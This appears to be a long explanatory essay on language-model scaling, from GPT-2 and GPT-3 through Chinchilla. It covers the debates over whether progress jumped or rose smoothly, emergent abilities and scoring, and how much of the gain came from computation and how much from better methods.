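In 2023, *GPT 4 solves Gary Marcus induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. The prompts were famous by then, and commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen them in training. One commenter replied that the published articles mostly contained wrong answers, which would not obviously teach a model the right ones. The person who ran the test changed a couple of the examples, and GPT-4 did just as well. This is some evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorized the answers, but a couple of examples is a small sample. The clearest result is that these failures did not mark a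 limit on what language models could learn.

### Alexander's bet and Marcus's answer

Alexander ran his retest to explain a bet about AI-generated images. In 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 often attached details to the wrong object, such as putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander expected larger models to fix this soon. A reader called Vitor thought fixing it would take something close to general intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best available model drew at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail.

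Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to give a right answer but saw "zero qualitative change". In his view, the models still had no internal model of the world and merely matched patterns in more text. He thought the test should be whether a general kind of failure persists, not whether a model can handle an old example. He offered his own bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day.

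Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, because he expected them to succeed. Instead, he asked why the improvements Marcus admitted should stop short of human level. He had put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that a small child lacks a special faculty for modelling the world. He gave a 66% chance that a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030, but only a 40% chance that human-level AI would need no further major change of method. Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the last one's blunders, and added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works the same way.

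The bet took most of its three years to settle. DALL-E 2 had managed none of the five scenes. Alexander claimed victory after three months, but outside evaluators credited him with only one. A newer model managed two in January 2024. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's 4o model drew all five, and Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed the result.

Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won but denied that the model had mastered the skill. He asked 4o for five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander answered in *Open Thread 390* that 4o also succeeded on new prompts about as hard as the original five.

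Alexander was right about the examples, and more often right about what would happen next. Marcus was right that fixing a list of examples is weaker evidence than it looks. But he was slow to say which tasks would stay hard, so new failures could support his view while repairs didn't count against it. The results also don't isolate the effect of size, because the 2022 version of GPT-3 had extra training in following instructions and the reasoning models had much more reinforcement learning.

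### A forecast from before GPT-2

All the writers discussed above knew what GPT-2 could do. In 2016, before GPT-2 existed, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, including writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do this by 2026.

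One of OpenAI's samples responds to a prompt for a homework essay on the causes of the Civil War, which is almost exactly this task. Constantin thought it read like the work of a real C student. The essay spells Gettysburg two ways, credits Thomas Jefferson with a remark by John Adams, and drifts from slavery to states' rights and back without settling on an answer. GPT-2 did not meet the forecast, but seven years before the forecast date it was already producing work that might get a passing grade from a teacher who wasn't reading closely.

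Language models reached the milestone the researchers had forecast around the turn of 2023, three or four years early. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following March, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top mark, 5, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, and that its predecessor had earned a 4. One early success doesn't show that the researchers were too cautious in general, since an event given even odds of happening by a certain date should happen before then about half the time. The exact date also depends on the subject and the marker, and GPT-4 got only a 2 on each of the two Advanced Placement exams in English.

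## GPT-3, scaling laws and the dispute over whether progress jumped, 2020 to 2023

Among the four versions of GPT-2, the larger ones predicted text better on every test set. In January 2020 OpenAI published formulas for how loss falls as models grow, and in May it announced GPT-3, a model over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. The formulas predicted loss accurately, but not which new tasks GPT-3 would be able to do. People who expected steady progress and people who expected sudden jumps both found support in GPT-3.

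### Power laws for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's loss to its size, its training text or the computation used to train it. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for such formulas at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger shares of the available data, which took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For recurrent networks that predicted words from the One Billion Word Benchmark, they found

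loss ∝ (amount of text)^−0.0656

With an exponent of −0.0656, doubling the training text lowers the loss by about 4.4%. Earlier theory had mostly suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Halving the loss would take four times as much text with an exponent of −0.5, but takes about 39,000 times as much with −0.0656, if English is predictable enough for the loss to fall that far.

The exponent hardly depended on the network's design. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5% worse than two-layer ones but improved at the same rate, and a recurrent network of a rather different design also improved at that rate. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and a better design moved the line down without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues had not yet found anything that changed the slope.

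Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar work on transformers at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on an extended version of GPT-2's training text. For a model with plenty of text and training time, the loss in nats per token was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out the vectors for tokens and positions. GPT-2 has about 1.47 billion of these, so

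L = (59,700)^0.076 = 2.31 nats

GPT-3 has about 174 billion, which gives

L = (506)^0.076 = 1.61 nats

Each doubling in size lowers the loss by 5%, so making the model 118 times as large should lower it by 30%, which takes perplexity from about 10 per token to about 5. This calculation assumes unlimited text, which makes it too favourable to GPT-3. A companion formula based on computation gives a loss of about 1.76 nats, or a perplexity of about 5.8, for the amount of computation that OpenAI used.

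The network's shape mattered very little. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2, which had 48 narrower ones. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on web pages like those in the training text. LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of the context window but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect from a network that makes only rough use of distant words.

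Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the formulas and warned that it was hard to know when to trust them. The formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough, because the loss predicted from computation eventually falls below the lowest loss the training text allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that this would happen at a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of the computation they estimated for that point.

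Kaplan and colleagues' most influential result was about how to use more computation. With ten times as much, they recommended making the model about five times as large and training it on only about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because in their formulas, increasing the text lowers loss more than increasing the model size by the same factor. But larger models also learned more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models and stopping well before they had learned all they could.

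### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) followed this advice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and a window of 2,048 tokens, but its design is otherwise close to GPT-2's. The largest comparable model before it, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had appeared three months earlier with 17 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered version of Common Crawl and the rest from Reddit links, books and Wikipedia. It also trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens. The losses of all eight models stayed close to the power law, which now held for up to a hundred times more computation than Kaplan and colleagues had tested.

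On the Penn Treebank, GPT-3's perplexity was 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2, an improvement of 0.80 bits per word. Brown and colleagues dropped most of the other test sets on which OpenAI had scored GPT-2, because GPT-3's training text contained all of the Wikipedia sets and much of the One Billion Word Benchmark. They considered the Penn Treebank safe from this overlap because it is older than the modern web.

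The paper was mainly about learning from examples in the prompt. For one test, the researchers inserted a random symbol between the letters of each word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". They gave GPT-3 up to 100 solved puzzles followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text without changing any of its parameters. GPT-3 solved 8% of the puzzles with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with the full set. Such puzzles must be rare on the web, so the researchers thought GPT-3 was probably learning the task from the prompt. Even with examples, however, it almost never managed to reverse the letters of a word.

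Larger models made better use of examples. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 often guessed words that couldn't end the sentence. Examples with a blank at the end showed GPT-3 that the answer should be a single final word, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. The same examples lowered the accuracy of the smallest version of GPT-3 by almost 20 points.

GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 on several other tasks. On the conversational reading test CoQA, it scored 85 with examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2 and 89 for people. On the factual questions where GPT-2 had scored 4%, GPT-3 scored 15% without examples and 30% with them. It remained weak at comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one follows from the other. Most scores rose fairly smoothly from the smallest version to the largest.

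Arithmetic was an exception. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit problems only half the time and everything harder less than 10% of the time. Copying can explain little of this, because Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which makes sense only if the model was doing some kind of addition.

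To test GPT-3's writing, the researchers took 25 headlines from a news website and had each version of the model write an article of about 200 words for each headline. No one selected the best articles. Around 80 Americans per version then judged whether articles were written by a person or a machine. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Parameters | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 million, deliberately bad text | 86% |
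| 125 million | 76% |
| 350 million | 61% |
| 760 million | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% |
| 13 billion | 55% |
| 175 billion | 52% |

In a second experiment with articles of about 500 words, readers were again right 52% of the time. This is better evidence of fluency than OpenAI's hand-picked GPT-2 samples, but a short news story is easy to imitate, and readers couldn't check its facts. Readers' accuracy had already fallen to 62% with the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which was about the size of GPT-2. Guessing would give 50%, so the test could show a difference of at most 12 points between that version and the full GPT-3, while arithmetic showed a very large difference.

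### The 2022 correction

Many laboratories followed the same advice. Two years after GPT-3, the largest models had up to 530 billion parameters, but most were still trained on only about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this was a poor use of computation. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and estimated the best balance between size and text in three ways. All three estimates suggested that the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computation, a laboratory should train a model roughly three times as large on roughly three times as much text.

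Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different result from Kaplan and colleagues partly because of how the earlier models were trained. Researchers gradually shrink the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, because small adjustments near the end lower the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for shrinking them in runs of every length. Partway through a long schedule, the adjustments are still large, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimated balance between model size and amount of text. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

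One of the three methods fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from too little training. Enlarging the model reduces only the second term. If the third is already the larger problem, most of the added computation is wasted. By these estimates a model of GPT-3's size needed around four trillion tokens, over ten times what it had.

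To test the result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This took as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large collection of test texts better than Gopher. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75, a difference of only 0.11 bits per word. On the MMLU exam questions, however, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Hoffmann and colleagues trusted the exam result more, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much text as Gopher and might have seen more of the text used in the prediction tests.

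*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind the fitted formula and disputed its confidence intervals. The original range for one exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which is very narrow for a few hundred training runs. The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher doesn't depend on that fit.

The straight line that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 was accurate for models trained the way theirs were, but a better balance of model size and training text gave a lower loss for the same computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models because different training conditions can produce different slopes. Anyone who extends such a line also assumes that nobody will find a better way to train models.

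### How many years ahead of the trend

To say whether GPT-3 was a jump, one needs a way to measure jumps. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, measures them in years of earlier progress:

size of the jump = years the old trend needed to reach the new level − years that actually passed

The group calls a departure from trend a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one if it equals at least a hundred. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events were clearly large discontinuities, and another five were clearly between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are an obvious example of a large one. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. At the earlier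 rate, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years.

Whether progress jumped can depend heavily on which curve one extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

In November 2021 Matthew Barnett, who worked on forecasting AI progress, posted a chart on the forum LessWrong showing the best Penn Treebank scores over time. GPT-3 beat the trend, but Barnett judged that ordinary progress would have reached its score in another year or two. He called it a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one. He saw no break when the transformer arrived. Scores had improved fairly smoothly since at least 2014 and continued to improve at about the same rate through 2018.

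A rough calculation gives a similar answer for GPT-3. Loss fell by about 0.25 bits per word each year between the LSTM of 2014, which had a perplexity of 78.4, and GPT-2 in February 2019, which had 35.8. At that rate, GPT-3's further drop of 0.80 bits would have taken a little over three years. It took 15 months, so GPT-3 was nearly two years ahead of the trend. Extending the trend in perplexity instead of loss puts GPT-3 only about four months ahead.

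Neither figure is close to ten years, but a ten-year jump was probably impossible on this test. To be ten years ahead of the loss trend in May 2020, a model would have needed a perplexity of about 5 per word, or roughly 0.4 bits per character, which is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6. Unlike the power of a bomb, loss can improve only up to a limit, so a large discontinuity is much harder to find in it.

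The Penn Treebank scores also mix two kinds of result. Most of the earlier models learned English from the test's own small training set. GPT-2 and GPT-3 never trained on that set, but GPT-3 trained on over 200,000 times as many words of other text. The test's format, including its missing punctuation, was unfamiliar to GPT-3. The chart doesn't show how much better GPT-3 would have done with some training on the format, or how much better the older networks would have done with 300 billion tokens. It is a fair record of the best available score in each year but a poor guide to how fast the methods were improving.

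The same problem weakens the finding about the transformer. Transformer-XL's advantage over LSTMs was far greater on the One Billion Word Benchmark than on the much smaller Penn Treebank, so scores from a small data set were unlikely to show a break. Barnett himself thought progress might have sped up after 2017 in a way his data could not show.

### The argument of 2021

Barnett posted his chart during a longer argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of AI for two decades, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Christiano expected AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden break. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that already has nearly as large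 an effect.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed this reasoning in a published chat. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that the precursors must have proportional effects. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but not ones that flew at a fifth of its speed. Similarly, a chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a person's, yet no chimpanzee gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. He argued that one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly, but "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

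Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees. He argued that evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, so their usefulness could change abruptly as a side effect. Engineers do try to make AI useful, and what people work on directly tends to improve gradually. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might differ from evolution, and that it gave no reason to treat smooth progress as the default.

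Both sides had data on GPT-3. Gwern, who had been testing it since 2020, replied to Barnett that its importance had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank. Gwern argued that nobody could have known from the trend line that a model at one point would be a toy and one slightly further along would be useful. Asked at what loss a model would learn from examples, solve a well-known benchmark, support a large business or break into computers, Gwern's imagined forecaster could only give the next point on the line.

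Barnett had suggested that GPT-3 got so much attention because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern pointed out that OpenAI had published the paper without even a blog post, and Barnett withdrew the word "marketing". In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also admits being surprised by GPT-3. Results from the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had suggested to Gwern that the scaling curves were starting to bend, but they did not. Gwern also found GPT-3's writing far more creative than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

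Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern's list of questions and said it was part of why he found it hard to bet with Christiano. He cared about milestones, and smooth lines don't show where these are. But he acknowledged that milestones are hard to define precisely enough for a bet, and much easier to pick out afterwards.

Christiano and Barnett replied that one could extrapolate measures other than loss. Christiano offered to predict benchmark scores, the jobs AI would do and the money people would pay for it, and asked Yudkowsky to propose another measure if he thought none of these mattered. Christiano thought GPT-3 had surprised people because it continued trends that pessimists had expected, for weak reasons, to break. Barnett added that researchers routinely study the link between loss and other measures. For example, in tests of a Google chatbot, people's ratings of how sensible and specific its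 answers were had improved almost in line with its perplexity. He accepted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, had jumped, but he asked the doubters to name a jump in advance, because anyone can find a few by searching afterwards.

Gwern asked who in 2018 had predicted what GPT-2 would do at 1.5 billion parameters, or that a larger model would learn from examples. Barnett could name nobody, but he considered this a much more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's score on time. Another commenter compared the trend line to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The commenter argued that nobody could have used Moore's law to predict when the iPhone would appear, but that it was a good reason to expect more surprises of that size.

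Grace's study includes a case in which a smooth trend produced a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger ship. Planes had been getting steadily faster and flying further, but they couldn't make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Someone who followed the trend in range could have predicted the jump, because the width of the ocean was known. For language models, nobody in 2021 knew how low the loss had to fall before a given ability would appear. Gwern was right that the loss line alone could not show this, and Barnett was right that a lack of predictions is not evidence that the abilities arrived without warning.

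Forecasts of task scores, which Christiano and Barnett preferred, had mixed success. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted the best MMLU scores for June 2022 and June 2023, and their predictions averaged 57.1% and 63.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues compared these averages with Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% in March 2022, more than a year before the forecasters expected a score of 63.4%. That is a substantial error for a two-year forecast, but again far less than ten years of progress.

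### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth change in loss "can mask major qualitative improvements". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called such improvements emergent abilities. They defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. For tasks with examples in the prompt, the paper used a more practical test, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), of whether performance is random up to a certain scale and then rises to "well-above random".

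GPT-3's arithmetic looks like a good example, as does its result on a difficult test of whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. On this test, all seven smaller versions scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best specialised system. If many abilities behave like this, Gwern's complaint is justified, because the scores of small models give no sign that larger ones will improve.

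In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) summarises the effect as plotting xⁿ instead of x. If x rises steadily, xⁿ stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, the model gives each correct digit the same probability, and a mistake in one digit doesn't affect the others. If the loss per digit is L nats, then

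chance of one digit being right = e^(−L)

chance of all five being right = e^(−5L)

Suppose the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times as large. The loss on general text falls much more slowly, but the faster rate keeps the table short.

| Relative model size | Loss per digit | One digit right | Average digits right, out of 5 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
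| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The average number of correct digits rises steadily from the start. The share of correct answers is almost zero for the two smallest models, and a researcher who tested only the sizes 1, 10 and 1,000 would see it jump from 2% to 37%. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted many published jumps using scores that give partial credit, and most of them became smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer's group accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

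The same reasoning accounts for part of GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version was right less than 10% of the time and GPT-3 was right 80% of the time. If an answer needs three correct digits, those scores correspond to per-digit accuracy of less than 46% for the smaller model and 93% for GPT-3, so an increase of at least eightfold becomes about twofold. This estimate is rough because some answers have four digits and a single GPT-3 token can cover several digits.

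GPT-3 is 13 times as large as the next-largest version, whereas each of the other versions is only two or three times as large as the one before. A commenter in the 2021 discussion had noticed this and suggested that arithmetic might improve quite smoothly with size, and that OpenAI had jumped halfway up the curve in one step. Even if so, the suddenness of the release may matter more than the smoothness of the curve to someone who has to prepare for the next model.

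The scoring explanation also leaves open which score matters. A sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run, so all-or-nothing scores are often the best measure of whether a model is useful. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this usefulness need not come without warning, because a researcher who measures partial success in small models may see it increase first. This supports Barnett and Christiano's claim that one can extrapolate task performance. But the researcher has to choose the right partial score beforehand, and researchers did most of this rescoring after the large models already existed.

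### Thresholds in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du and colleagues, tested the scoring explanation on models at different stages of training. They used MMLU and a similar collection of Chinese exam questions, C-Eval. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question is all-or-nothing, so they added two continuous scores. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth:

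Brier score = average over questions of Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for option i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that is certain and right scores 0, while one that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If the scoring were the whole explanation, these two measures should have improved gradually from the beginning.

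All three scores began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues therefore defined an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as one that only models with a lower loss have. Under this definition, a small model trained for a long time can have the same abilities as a large one trained briefly.

The two findings can be reconciled. Multiplying probabilities explains jumps on tasks with long answers, such as sums, but not on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. A model may also have to learn how the letters correspond to the listed answers before its knowledge can affect its choice, and until then even the continuous scores would stay flat. That would be a real threshold, though partly one of learning the exam format. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that an ability is not unpredictable if another score makes it predictable. *Why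 are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) observes that they didn't object to all-or-nothing scores as such. The tests by Du and colleagues show that changing the score doesn't always make an ability predictable.

Later work on a much simpler problem also found that loss is a better guide than size. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) examined when transformers of several sizes learn to recall a sequence from earlier in their input and continue it. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but nearly all the models learned a given part of the task at about the same loss, around 0.065 for one part and slightly above 0.1 for another. The exception was the smallest model, which on one measure did so at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. These models predicted artificial sequences, so the loss values don't apply to text, but the results show that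 one task can contain several thresholds even for a single kind of model.

If this holds for language models in general, it partly answers Gwern. Once an ability had appeared in one model, a forecaster could note the loss at which it appeared and use the loss line to estimate when other models would reach that loss. The ability's first appearance would still be a surprise, because Du and colleagues found their thresholds by looking at models that had already crossed them.

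Other researchers doubt that the shape of a curve can settle what has changed inside a model. The 2025 paper on small transformers looked for transitions using internal measures instead of test scores and found abrupt changes, which suggests that scoring is not responsible for all of them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, argues that a sudden rise in performance is not enough to show emergence. In their view, evidence could include a new and more compact way of representing a problem inside the network, or a break in the scaling law itself. Correct sums alone do not show emergence, since a calculator does arithmetic perfectly because engineers built the methods in. By that standard, GPT-3's jump from under 10% to 80% on three-digit addition shows that it had gained an ability, but finding out whether it had learned a general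 method for adding would require looking inside the network.

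## How much of the gain came from compute, data and better methods

GPT-3 was nearly two years ahead of the trend in Penn Treebank loss, but it was also over a hundred times as large as GPT-2. How long such a trend will continue depends on what is driving it. A company that starts with a small budget can increase it a hundredfold once or twice before running short of money, chips or electricity. A better training method costs little to reuse and lets every later budget produce a better model, but nobody can plan when it will be discovered.

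### Computation from GPT-1 to GPT-3

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a database of over 3,500 models, with estimates of how many arithmetic operations it took to train many of them. Epoch AI lists these figures for OpenAI's first three GPT models:

| Model | Date | Operations in training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 106 times |
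| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 163 times |

A common rule of thumb gives the computation C for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³, which matches the table. The figure for GPT-2 is less certain because OpenAI's paper gives little detail about how many times the model went through its training text. Epoch AI's estimate implies about 200 billion tokens. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion, which would halve GPT-2's computation and make the two increases about 50 and 335 times. The total increase from GPT-1 to GPT-3 would still be about 17,000 times, in just under two years.

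Across AI as a whole, training computation has grown about 4.4 times a year since 2010, or 19 times in two years. OpenAI could increase its training computation so much faster because GPT-1 was small for its time. Google's 2016 translation system had already used over three times as much computation as GPT-2. According to Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, the largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds around mid-2020, and growth in their training computation then slowed to about five times a year. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much computation as GPT-3 but appeared almost three years later.

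Nobody could sustain the growth of 2018 to 2020 for long, but spending has kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our Latest Work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Scaling*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which surged in 2023, has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

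### Estimating progress in methods from published scores

Researchers also learned to reach a lower loss with the same amount of computation. To measure this, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected scores on the Penn Treebank and two Wikipedia test sets from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers the 231 models, from 2012 to 2023, for which they had enough information.

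They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that better methods work like a steady increase in both parameters and training tokens:

loss = A / (N × e^(a × years))^α + B / (D × e^(b × years))^β

Here a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. If a is 0.7, the number of parameters a model needs to do the same job halves each year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they hadn't used to fit it.

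The preferred model in "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that rate, better methods would have contributed a factor of about 3.5 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, compared with 163 from extra computation.

Dividing the credit over longer periods is harder because the effects don't add up. Suppose perplexity starts at 100, and more computation alone lowers it to 40, better methods alone lower it to 80, and both together lower it to 30. Computation gets credit for 60 of the 70 points if it is counted first but only 50 if methods are counted first, and methods get the rest. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, which average the credit over all possible orders. In this example, computation would get 55 points,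 or 79%.

By this measure, Ho and colleagues credited 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and the rest to better methods. Scale accounted for about 59% of the predicted gain between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, but 95% of the gain between an early transformer language model and GPT-2. This agrees with OpenAI's description of GPT-2 as a direct scale-up.

The formula measures data only by the number of tokens, so gains from more text count as scale, while gains from better text appear as gains from better methods. The estimates are also uncertain because researchers often introduced new methods and larger models at the same time. The halving time implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a gain close to that size.

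### The transformer's advantage grows with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those 22,000-fold gains by experiment. They changed one part of a small modern transformer at a time, such as the way it encodes word positions, the step that keeps its numbers in a steady range, or the rule for adjusting its parameters. They then measured how each change affected the computation needed to reach a fixed loss.

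Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Three untested improvements might add more. Other researchers' estimates suggest a factor of about 2 for using only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives about 76, still far short of 22,000.

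The experiments had used very little computation, so the team next tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the largest with 20.5 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each design:

loss above the minimum = a × C^(−s)

The minimum is the loss of an ideal predictor, estimated at 1.9 nats. The exponent s was larger for transformers, so their loss fell faster as computation increased. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats.

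Solving the formula for C shows why the gap widens:

C = (a / loss above the minimum)^(1/s)

An LSTM has a smaller s, and so a larger 1/s, which means it needs a larger multiple of its computation to get the same percentage reduction in the loss above the minimum. Based on the two measured gaps, each further 10% reduction in that loss makes the transformer's advantage about 1.6 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage of transformers over LSTMs to about 77 times at the amount of computation typical of 2017 and 352 times at the amount typical of 2023, which was 1.3 × 10²² operations. An LSTM trained with the 2023 amount would do only as well as a transformer trained with about twice the computation used for GPT-1.

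The transformer seems to have changed the slope, which nothing known to Hestness and colleagues in 2017 had done. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 improved at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those improvements have not changed the slope. The better balance between model size and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended also saves more at larger scales, and the saving was a factor of about 3.7 in 2023. With smaller gains included, the total is about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the 22,000.

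These larger figures depend on a long extrapolation from small models. LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers but have published little on large LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. But the team checked that the transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gains if the difference between the slopes was 25% larger or smaller.

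### Why the transformer left no visible break

Barnett saw no break in the Penn Treebank scores when the transformer arrived. Ho and colleagues looked for one by comparing the rate of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, the year of the transformer, but the other dates made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they warned that their data could have missed a smaller one. They estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

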